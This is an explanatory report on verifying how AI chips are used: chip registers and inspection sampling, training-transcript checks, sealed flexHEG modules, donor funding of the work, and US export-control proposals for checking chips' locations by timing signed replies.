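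The verifier also needs to know which chips exist. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips, so Shavit proposed following each chip from the factory to its buyer and keeping a register of owners. Inspectors would pick chips from the register at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

### How many chips to inspect

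The arithmetic is the same as for the network tap's random challenges. If a share *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors examine *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With a 1% share and 300 inspections, the chance of finding nothing is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors succeed about 95% of the time.

A chip that took part might not have saved a snapshot yet. If each chip saves *r* snapshots a day on average, the chance that it has saved at least one after *t* days is 1 − e^(−*rt*). At Shavit's suggested rate of one every ten days, this chance is 95% after a month. That lowers the inspectors' chance in the example only slightly, to 94%.

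The share itself depends on the size of the run:

*f* = *H* / (*aTC*)

Here *H* is the number of operations in the run, *a* is the number one chip performs in a day, *T* is the length of the run in days and *C* is the number of chips the owner has. Larger runs are therefore easier to catch. Shavit calculated that if an owner had 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would require about 24,300 inspections a year, compared with 771 for a run about 30 times larger.

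Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. Catching a run of about 10^25 operations among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The 1,000 figure is a guess because nobody had done such an inspection. The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the permitted size, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit isn't evidence of a violation.

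Using fewer chips for longer lowers a cheater's overall chance of detection by less than 5%, because each inspection is less likely to succeed but the inspectors get more rounds. It is harder to detect a run shared by several owners who each lend a few chips. Shavit proposes sampling all the world's chips as if they had one owner, which is practical only for the largest runs.

### What the scheme takes for granted

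The arithmetic is easy, but it works only if the register is complete and every chip on it keeps accurate logs. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without the necessary security features. The chipmaker would have to approve only firmware that saves snapshots, and the verifier would have to trust that the chipmaker had not added a back door for the owner. Shavit accepted that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and relied on inspectors to notice the damage.

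AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit had no reliable way for the firmware to distinguish that work from training. Until somebody found a way, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner agreed to enrol. This is a large gap if the owner is under suspicion.

The scheme also assumes that the most dangerous models will keep needing large training runs on specialised chips. Shavit noted that researchers disagreed about this.

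Even the transcript check was unfinished, and other researchers had already fooled the existing checks. It was originally meant for ownership disputes, in which a cheat doesn't have the real transcript and won't spend more than the cost of training to fake one. A state hiding a forbidden training run has the real transcript and might pay twice the training cost for a convincing fake.

### One part gets a test

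Four months later, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested this part of the scheme on a small language model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They trained it on four Nvidia chips and saved 18 checkpoints.

Their main test uses a quirk of training. A model briefly becomes unusually good at predicting the data it has just seen. For a piece of data *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they measured

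*M*(*d*, *W*) = average error on unseen data − error on *d*

If the transcript is genuine, *M* should on average be highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on *d*. A checkpoint the prover made up lacks this pattern. The verifier could run the new tests on a 1% sample of the data with about 1.3% of the compute used for training, not counting reruns.

Choi and colleagues also made the order of the training data depend on a hash of the data. If a prover changes a single bit of the data, the order changes completely, so the prover can't easily design a false dataset afterwards that leads to the same model.

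The tests caught transcripts that joined two runs or left out some of the claimed data. They could not detect extra data that the prover had not declared, because a verifier can't test for data it doesn't know about. However, when the team secretly added 5% of computer code to one segment, the weights changed more than usual, and rerunning the segment confirmed the cheating. A modest addition to only a few segments would still go undetected.

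The method requires the prover to disclose its data and weights, and the verifier to have similar hardware. It does not work for reinforcement learning, which developers of leading models now rely on heavily, because the training data depends on what the model does and so cannot be fixed in advance.

Two years later most of these difficulties remained. Baker and colleagues still listed as open problems how to detect data and code crafted to fool a partial rerun, and how to verify what a chip is running when its owner tries to disguise it. They expected that states could probably get around checks on or near the chip until researchers made substantial progress. Somebody also still had to build the trusted clusters. In 2026 Amodo was building a pilot system for rerunning work, with network taps instead of Shavit's firmware.

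### Why the work stayed on paper

Lack of access to chip firmware largely explains why Shavit's team tested only one of the three parts of his scheme, the one that needed no help from a chipmaker or a government. But it can't explain why chipmakers built nothing, since Nvidia had already used signed firmware in 2021 to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips. Shavit cited this as a precedent for the logging he proposed.

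Nvidia had no customer for the logging. Shavit's scheme also included protected start-up, attestation and encryption, and chipmakers sold versions of these because customers wanted to protect their own models and data. Saving snapshots for an inspector slows the chip down without benefiting the buyer. Brundage and colleagues had warned in 2020 that consumers and policymakers might not demand checks just because they were possible. The lack of a buyer seems the better explanation for what chipmakers did, but researchers still ran experiments. Choi and Shavit had fellowships from Open Philanthropy, a large donor organisation, and Choi also had a Canadian government scholarship.

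The effect of having no legal duty is harder to judge, because no country had such a duty to serve as a comparison. When Shavit wrote, the EU's AI Act and an American bill on algorithms were still proposals, and China's register covered recommendation algorithms. Nvidia's mining limit and security features show that a chipmaker will build such features without a law if it has another reason. A law could have supplied the reason by forcing data-centre owners to buy chips with logging, so the lack of a legal duty and the lack of buyers may be largely the same explanation.

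None of the three explains everything. Shavit suggested that responsible companies could immediately start publishing hashes of their training transcripts, which required no law, customer or new firmware. But Choi and colleagues tested their method on models they had trained themselves and on the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, which had published the exact order of its training data. Developers' records were evidently also hard to get, although a team with four chips could not have rerun much of a leading model's training.

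The proposals were also not ready to build. A chipmaker that wanted to adopt Shavit's scheme in 2023 would have found that the transcript check still depended on solving a list of open problems. As a doctoral student, Shavit needed to produce papers, and his work on verification became a thesis.

Shavit then joined OpenAI. The work there included dealing with the American and British government institutes that test AI and helping to revise the company's framework for managing dangerous capabilities, according to MATS's profile *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)*. Schmidt Sciences' *Yonadav Shavit* lists earlier work, before Harvard, on AI policy and grantmaking at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation. Brundage, by contrast, moved from leading policy teams at OpenAI to the auditing nonprofit, and had earlier worked at Oxford and at a research agency of the US Department of Energy, according to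 IFP's *Miles Brundage*.

They also knew each other's work. Shavit thanked Brundage, Mauricio Baker and Lennart Heim for comments on the 2023 scheme, and all three co-wrote the RAND-led overview two years later. When different institutions in this field propose similar designs, it may be because the same few people had read each other's drafts.

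## Designs paid for by donors and written by think tanks, 2024 to 2025

Shavit's scheme had no buyer in 2023, and no law required anyone to build it. Over the next two years, a few donors paid for designs, prototypes and workshops on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of AI chips or their low-level software that help check or limit how the chips are used. Think tanks, some with money from the same donors, wrote reports explaining to governments what these mechanisms could do.

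### A sealed module beside the chip

The most ambitious design of these years is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, conceived by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody can get around the check, even by highly skilled physical tampering, without permanently ruining the device, and that whoever sets the rules can change them without changing the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into a fuller design. Dalrymple co-wrote it, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

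The AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could read it, encrypt it and sign statements about it. This processor would do the checking that Shavit had assigned to firmware that the chipmaker would have to approve, and its design would be open source so that rival governments could each examine it.

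To show how large a training run was, the processors would send signed receipts along with the work. Suppose three devices put *X*, *Y* and *Z* operations into a result. Each attaches a receipt, a later processor adds them up, and the verifier learns only that

*X* + *Y* + *Z* < *L*

where *L* is the agreed limit. The exact size of the run stays secret, as does everything else about the model. The processors have to track where each operation came from, or they would count some of them twice.

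A verifier could also use the receipts to help show that no large training run took place, by comparing the total work they record with the work the chips could have done, as in Scher and Thiergart's proposal. A cheater might still bring in work done elsewhere, for instance by disguising it as training data. Petrie and colleagues thought this problem was probably solvable, but nobody had solved it.

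The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a large training run unless the model passes a test. The chip's owner alone could have the power to change the rules, or every update could require digital signatures from a group of states. The processor might also block the chip if the owner didn't install an update about every three months. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse such a system if it were worldwide. They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, or limiting the devices to verification.

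Sensors in the enclosure would detect an attempt to open it and set off circuits that wipe the device's secrets, including the key that signs the receipts. The circuits could also blow microscopic fuses to destroy the AI chip. They would be separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger them remotely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), a call for proposals, adds an internal power source so the protection works when the chip is unplugged. The fund did not expect the device to be unbreakable. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so it may be enough if opening each one is expensive and often fails.

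Dalrymple originally wanted a device that enforced its rules without sending information to anybody, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably can't work this way. A chip that searches software for security holes does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the holes or exploit them, so the verifier has to look at more than the chip. Nobody could justify trusting a new device completely either, so occasional inspections are necessary, and inspectors need a register of who owns the chips and where they are. The original idea also relied on limits that no later update could remove, such as a ban on back doors. Somebody would have to define a back door exactly, in firmware that had to be right the first time because nobody could ever change it.

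The report also estimates when states would keep to an agreement that such devices monitor. The agreement would be stable if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the race that followed, racing carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as the agreement. In a simplified calculation where the agreement is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping it. Faster detection would lower the cheater's chance of winning and make cheating the worse choice.

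Petrie and colleagues expected the full design to take several years. A cheaper early version might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor and rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical security. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

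### Two calls for proposals

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for wealthy donors. Its flexHEG round in 2024 had three: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI; and the biotechnology entrepreneur Blake Borgeson. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published these recommended grants:

| Recipient | Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Borgeson | Total |
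|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, security layers | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
| Earendil, standards infrastructure | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
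| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
| Total | $2,699,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $4,099,000 |

Three companies (Amodo, Earendil and TamperSec) were due to receive about three quarters of the money, and no recipient was a chipmaker. All of Tallinn's share went to the three companies, while the Future of Life Institute's went only to universities and nonprofits. The difference may reflect the funders' preferences, or just the rules that a charity has to follow.

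The fund wanted documented prototypes within 12 months and was willing to pay extra for speed. By default, recipients had to publish their designs and code for anyone to use, except where publication would weaken the tamper protection. This condition makes sense because rival states would have to inspect the design, but it is also easier for a donor to impose than for an investor, who needs something to sell.

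Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* followed in 2025, with a wider scope and a planned budget of $2 million to $10 million. Longview advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. It also offered to fund workshops, because specialists in hardware security, cryptography and AI rarely meet. A workshop in August 2024 had led to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which surveys possible mechanisms, attacks on them and open research questions.

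The two calls differ most on the need to verify where chips are. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hoped that flexHEGs would make chip registers, location checks and human inspections unnecessary. Longview put location verification at the top of its list and wanted a prototype that could locate an Nvidia chip to within 100 to 500 kilometres.

The fund wanted protection against state-level attackers, while Longview focused on actors who would cheat if they could do so unnoticed. Longview thought that a state willing to cheat openly would probably succeed, and that ordinary companies with no wish to cheat could be checked without special hardware.

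Longview preferred firmware updates and add-ons for existing Nvidia chips over anything that required a new chip. It thought the big chipmakers might eventually design and make the mechanisms themselves, so it asked applicants to explain how their work would influence the industry. It also wanted red-teaming of the security features already in Nvidia's chips, especially to find flaws that can't be fixed after manufacture.

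Longview's first example of a use is enforcing American export controls, and its second is a treaty between the US and China. Its list of projects follows roughly the same order. Location checks are followed by licences that a chip would need to run at full speed, which officials could refuse to chips in restricted countries. Power sensors that distinguish training from inference come fourth. But Longview also considered starting a dedicated organisation to build flexHEGs, with a first grant of $2 million to $10 million. The budget for the whole call was in the same range, so this treaty tool could have taken most of the money.

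Outsiders can't easily check whether it did. The call names no recipients, and Longview Philanthropy said in a 2025 review of its work that it sends the reports of its private funds only to their donors. The $4.1 million that is public does not follow Longview's order, since the other fund's call never mentions export controls. Longview may also have chosen its order partly because export controls were already law, while a treaty was only an idea. Even Petrie and colleagues, who wrote mainly about treaties, expected the first demand for flexHEG-like systems to come from export controls and from companies that wanted to protect their models.

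By 2026, the clearest results from a recipient of the 2024 grants were Amodo's sensing equipment for Kimpson's experiment and Amodo's unfinished network-tap pilot. Both work from outside the chip. Baker and colleagues classify flexHEGs as a kind of network tap, so the pilot partly overlaps with flexHEG work, but neither project is a sealed module that can stop a chip. Amodo's grant was for general support, so it isn't clear how much of this work the donors paid for. Longview had allowed two to three years for a complete flexHEG after a first grant, so there was no reason to expect one before 2027.

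### What the reports recommend

Both calls refer to two reports from January 2024. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, wanted AI chips to help enforce export controls soon and international agreements later. Its *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) points out that an iPhone already uses similar features to block unapproved apps, and estimates that leading chip companies could make AI chips secure enough in 18 months to four years. CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department reward these companies with access to markets, at no cost to the taxpayer, by promising lighter export limits for chips with certain security features. RAND's working paper, led by Gabriel Kulp, looked for technical features that would let the US exempt some chips from the controls.

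Later reports focused more on agreements between rival states. Scher and Thiergart wrote theirs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Baker's RAND-led team and Harack's mainly Oxford-based team both published their reports in July 2025.

| Report | Main purpose | Expected opponent | What could be used soonest |
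|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Export controls first, agreements later | Anyone from a careless company to an openly hostile user | Firmware that ties an exported chip to a licence |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Limits on large training runs, and checks on chips' locations and on model tests | A state with a large budget | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras |
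| Baker and colleagues | Rules on models, data and code | A state that acts together with its chipmakers and cloud companies | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying |
| Harack and colleagues | Five kinds of agreement, from sharing knowledge to regulation | A state that also uses AI for secret military work | Agreements to pool resources |

An organisation's mission partly predicts where its work began. A national security think tank began with export controls, and a nonprofit worried about extinction began with limits on training. But RAND's name is on one paper about exports and another about treaties, and Kulp worked on both. Scher and Thiergart accepted that a treaty might be unnecessary if export controls and very strong security preserved America's lead. They added that export controls would make a treaty easier to verify, because fewer governments would have many chips.

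Knowing who funded a paper helps even less in predicting which policy it addresses. Baker and colleagues list the donors to their centre at RAND, who include Tallinn, Longview, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both manage money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy therefore helped to pay for a study of treaties while also paying for work on export controls. It supported a project on enforcing those controls, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy*, and CNAS thanks it for funding a report on computing power around the world.

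Tallinn's gifts to RAND also did not obviously help flexHEGs, the design he was funding elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat flexHEGs as an example of one of six possible layers of verification, and warn that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware. They recommend more research money, from philanthropists among others, which would benefit people in their own field, but the many unsolved problems they found would be reason enough to recommend it.

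The same mechanism can serve both export controls and checks on a training limit. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about changes to the model's weights, whereas a model answering users' questions sends out only a little text. A group of, say, 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow link to everything else can therefore serve a model but can't efficiently join a big training run. Kulp's team described a version of this in the 2024 paper on export controls. Scher and Thiergart developed it as a check on a training limit and thought it needed only minor changes to existing technology. In this case, the mission determined the tool's purpose but had little influence on its design.

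These reports share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Onni Aarne worked on the CNAS report, the flexHEG design and the Oxford report. Scher helped to write the Oxford report, and Brundage contributed to both reports of July 2025. Their disagreements are more informative. In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues assumed that developers would be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so verifiers would have to cover small sites too. Baker and colleagues limited their study to operations with thousands of chips running for months. If the Oxford assumption is right, much of the hardware that donors were funding would have to be installed in many more buildings.

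### Do a few donors steer chip policy?

The money attracted critics before the flexHEG grants existed. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon warned that the network might crowd out other worries about AI and benefit leading AI companies with ties to it. Two months later, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023) described Bordelon's further reporting on RAND's role in President Biden's executive order on AI.

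The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connects this network to chip policy through the Horizon Institute, which pays fellows to work in government. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members fear an AI catastrophe. Horizon began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. One fellow worked in support of export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones.

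The article also quotes RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who once sat on Horizon's advisory board. He told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies that matter to their funders.

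Similar links exist for verification hardware. Longview offered to pay for a prototype of location verification. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sister organisation of a recipient in the 2024 round, endorsed a bill that would make location verification compulsory. The contact for applicants to that round was called Nora, presumably Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the flexHEG design. A small circle of donors, whom voters can't remove, can thus pay for the report that proposes a rule, the prototype that makes it look practical, the adviser who explains it to Congress and the group that endorses it. Chipmakers and their customers would bear the cost of the rule.

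The donors may also have a financial interest. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) depended on two AI companies going public. If so, money for checking AI companies would come partly from those companies' success.

By 2026 effective altruism faced criticism from left and right. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argued from the left that the movement's money increasingly goes to its own members. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, accused a network of donors, nonprofits and political committees of working to win public support for a compulsory slowdown. Senior figures in the Trump administration attacked the movement that September, according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy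 has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Critics of the attack called it a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI, according to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Nvidia, which had an obvious commercial reason to join in, used the label "doomer" against supporters of limits on chip sales, according to *nvidia comes out swinging as congress weighs limits on china*.

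None of these documents shows a donor telling a researcher what to conclude. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill. Matheny's remark is his own account, as chief executive, of RAND's influence. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what its fellows do. The Examiner notes that national security hawks support export controls for their own reasons, so the controls might well look the same without the donors.

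Defenders can also point out that much of the funding is disclosed, though this defence is stronger for some donors than for others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists what each donor gave to each recipient, and RAND names its donors and states that they have no influence over its findings. Without these disclosures, critics could hardly have traced the money. But two of the four people who recommended the Fund's 2024 grants remain anonymous, and Longview gives donors to its private funds information that it does not publish.

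Grantees also disagree with one another. Petrie and colleagues rejected parts of the flexHEG concept that the 2024 round had promoted, including the hope that it could make inspections unnecessary. Baker and colleagues argued that good verification could replace sweeping export bans and let American companies sell more chips, a conclusion that campaigners for tighter controls would probably not welcome. But these disagreements are mostly about methods. Everyone involved accepts that somebody should be able to check how large numbers of AI chips are used, and a researcher who thought this dangerous or pointless would have had less reason to apply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund invited proposals that challenged its assumptions, but only proposals about hardware for governing AI. Donors seem to have influenced which questions researchers studied more than how they answered them.

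That influence was large partly because so few others were paying. Baker and colleagues described a lack of work on the technical problems they listed, and named only two partial exceptions, the flexHEG round and Longview's call. ARIA had paid for the flexHEG report, and CNAS had urged American agencies to fund research outside the chip companies. Even if Longview spent its full $10 million, the two donor programmes would total about $14 million. The Pentagon spent more than that on seismology in an average year of the 1960s, even without adjusting for inflation.

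## Export controls, Nvidia and checks on where chips are, 2025 to 2026

Longview had put location verification at the top of its list, and American lawmakers wanted to make it compulsory. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but some have reached China through buyers in other countries. If chips could prove where they were, officials would know which ones to look for. Shavit's logging scheme had neither a buyer nor a law requiring it, whereas the US government wanted location verification and could threaten to require it. But Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, also controls the keys and firmware that any proof of location depends on.

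### Timing a reply

The check needs a trusted computer, called a landmark server, at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and returns the signature. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is different each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

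The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres is

*d* ≤ 200 × *t* / 2

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is therefore within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and every switch adds some delay. But radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier who suspects that a cheater has built a radio link has to allow for 1,500 km.

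| Round trip | Limit over fibre | Limit for the fastest possible signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The prototype that Longview wanted, accurate to between 100 and 500 km, would need replies within one to five milliseconds over fibre.

Signing takes time too. If a chip needs 2 milliseconds to sign, the verifier can subtract that from the measured delay and reduce the limit from 1,000 km to 800 km. This is safe only if nobody can make the chip sign faster. A cheater who halved the signing time could be 100 km beyond the 800 km limit.

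How much a reply proves depends on the server's distance from China. Singapore is about 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest large part of China, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be that far away, even if the signal went by radio. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the chip answered in less than a millisecond, and signing the reply might take longer.

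An owner can slow a chip's reply down but can't speed it up, so they can make a chip in Singapore appear to be in Shanghai, but not the reverse. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The server can repeat the challenge and keep the fastest time. Several servers can also narrow down the location, since the chip must be within the maximum distance each one measures.

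A smuggler can keep a chip off the internet, and the verifier then learns only that a chip on the sales list has stopped responding. This also proves little, but it may still be useful as a reason to send an inspector.

Relaying the challenge through a computer in Singapore to a chip in Shanghai doesn't work, because the detour adds delay. A cheater would have to copy the secret key out of the chip and put it in a computer near the server. This is difficult, but a state-level attacker might manage it, and so might anybody who obtained the key from the manufacturer. An owner could also move the chip after it passed the check, so the server has to keep repeating the check.

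Remote access is a larger gap in export controls. A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips would pass every location check.

### What the US government has required

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act. Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, as co-lead, according to FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would give exporters 180 days to equip advanced chips with location verification, and would require them to tell the Commerce Department if a chip was diverted, tampered with or moved from the place named in its licence. Later phases would add stronger protections.

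President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported the idea more cautiously. It recommended that the government explore using new and existing location features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern, but it didn't require companies to do anything.

The same month, House staff circulated a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). It would let an exporter verify location through a timed signal to a trusted landmark server, regular audits at the customer's site, or an American company's certification that it still has secure control of the chips. The Secretary of Commerce could approve other methods. An exporter could therefore comply without changing anything on a chip. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner praised this flexibility as a measured approach. The flexibility would make the bill easier to comply with, but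 it would also make the bill less likely to get a new tool built.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in 2026, according to the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*. By July its supporters expected to attach it to the annual defence bill in the Senate, along with two other bills on chip exports, as *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks, reported. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace, in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending.

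The negotiated defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026. It includes the Chip Security Act, according to a Swedish news report, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026). On 9 December the text was due to go to the House Rules Committee and then to both chambers for a final vote, so a legal duty to verify where chips are was close but did not yet exist.

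The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, published a rule on remote access to chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the rule's main changes, none of which requires chips to report their location.

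The threshold for "large amounts" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Linked data centres count as one. Somebody has to check the data centre's records of who rented what to find out whether Chinese customers are using more than this, because the timed signal can't show it. The newest rule therefore depends on company logs, which a dishonest operator can falsify.

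The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, not the bureau, with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this before. The bureau would still audit chip locations, so the officials who decide what a rule requires may not be the ones who know what the bureau can check.

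### Pressure from Beijing

China reacted to location tracking while it was still a proposal. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under American export limits. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, but published no evidence that the H20 had any. In the following weeks Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip.

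Nvidia replied on 5 August with a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Reber wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely. He argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit any hidden control, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. That American scheme of the 1990s would have given the government a key to encrypted calls, but researchers soon found flaws in it.

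Nvidia also had commercial reasons for this position. It made about $17 billion in China, or 13% of its revenue, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Buyers elsewhere might also hesitate to buy a chip that a foreign government could locate or switch off. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) argues that the company grew by selling to everyone, without needing to know where the chips ended up. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion to China, and pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes.

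The security argument could be right despite these interests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, also warned that compulsory location features could weaken systems that depend on American chips, including those of allies. Any new firmware can have faults, and a database of the world's AI chip locations would attract spies. But the argument is much stronger against a kill switch than against a location check that times a chip's reply. A chip can sign a random number without accepting any commands, and Nvidia's chips could already sign such messages for attestation. None of the location checks listed in the House draft would turn a chip off. A Chinese buyer might still worry about the stronger protections planned for later in the Senate bill.

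Reber distinguished hidden hardware controls from optional software that the user controls, such as features for finding a lost phone, and he did not rule out the optional kind. Four months later Nvidia announced a product that fitted this description.

It is hard to tell how much China's reaction shaped that product. The regulator had shown that even an American proposal could reduce Nvidia's sales, which gave the company a reason to make any location feature optional and open to inspection. But the Chinese government had other reasons to discourage purchases, above all to help its own chip industry. Reuters's sources said that in January 2026 it allowed three large technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip. A picture caption in the Washington Examiner said China was trying to balance its need for AI chips with support for domestic ones. The approval suggests that fear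 of tracking was not the main motive, because that fear should have made a more powerful chip from the same company less welcome.

### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia presented its software in December 2025 in a post titled "Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management". The software, later called Fleet Intelligence, mainly let customers monitor their chips' performance across several sites, but it could also indicate which country the chips were in. Reuters reported at the time that it would estimate this from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, the method described above. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed the location feature to Reuters but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

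Nvidia made the software generally available for free in May 2026, as Converge Digest reported in *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The company advertised it as a way to see all of a customer's chips in one place, monitor their health, and check cryptographically that nobody had tampered with them. Nvidia also published the project as open source.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said that in technical discussions Nvidia's representatives had responded "yeah, of course we can do this", but had put nothing in writing. His account comes from an interview in MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

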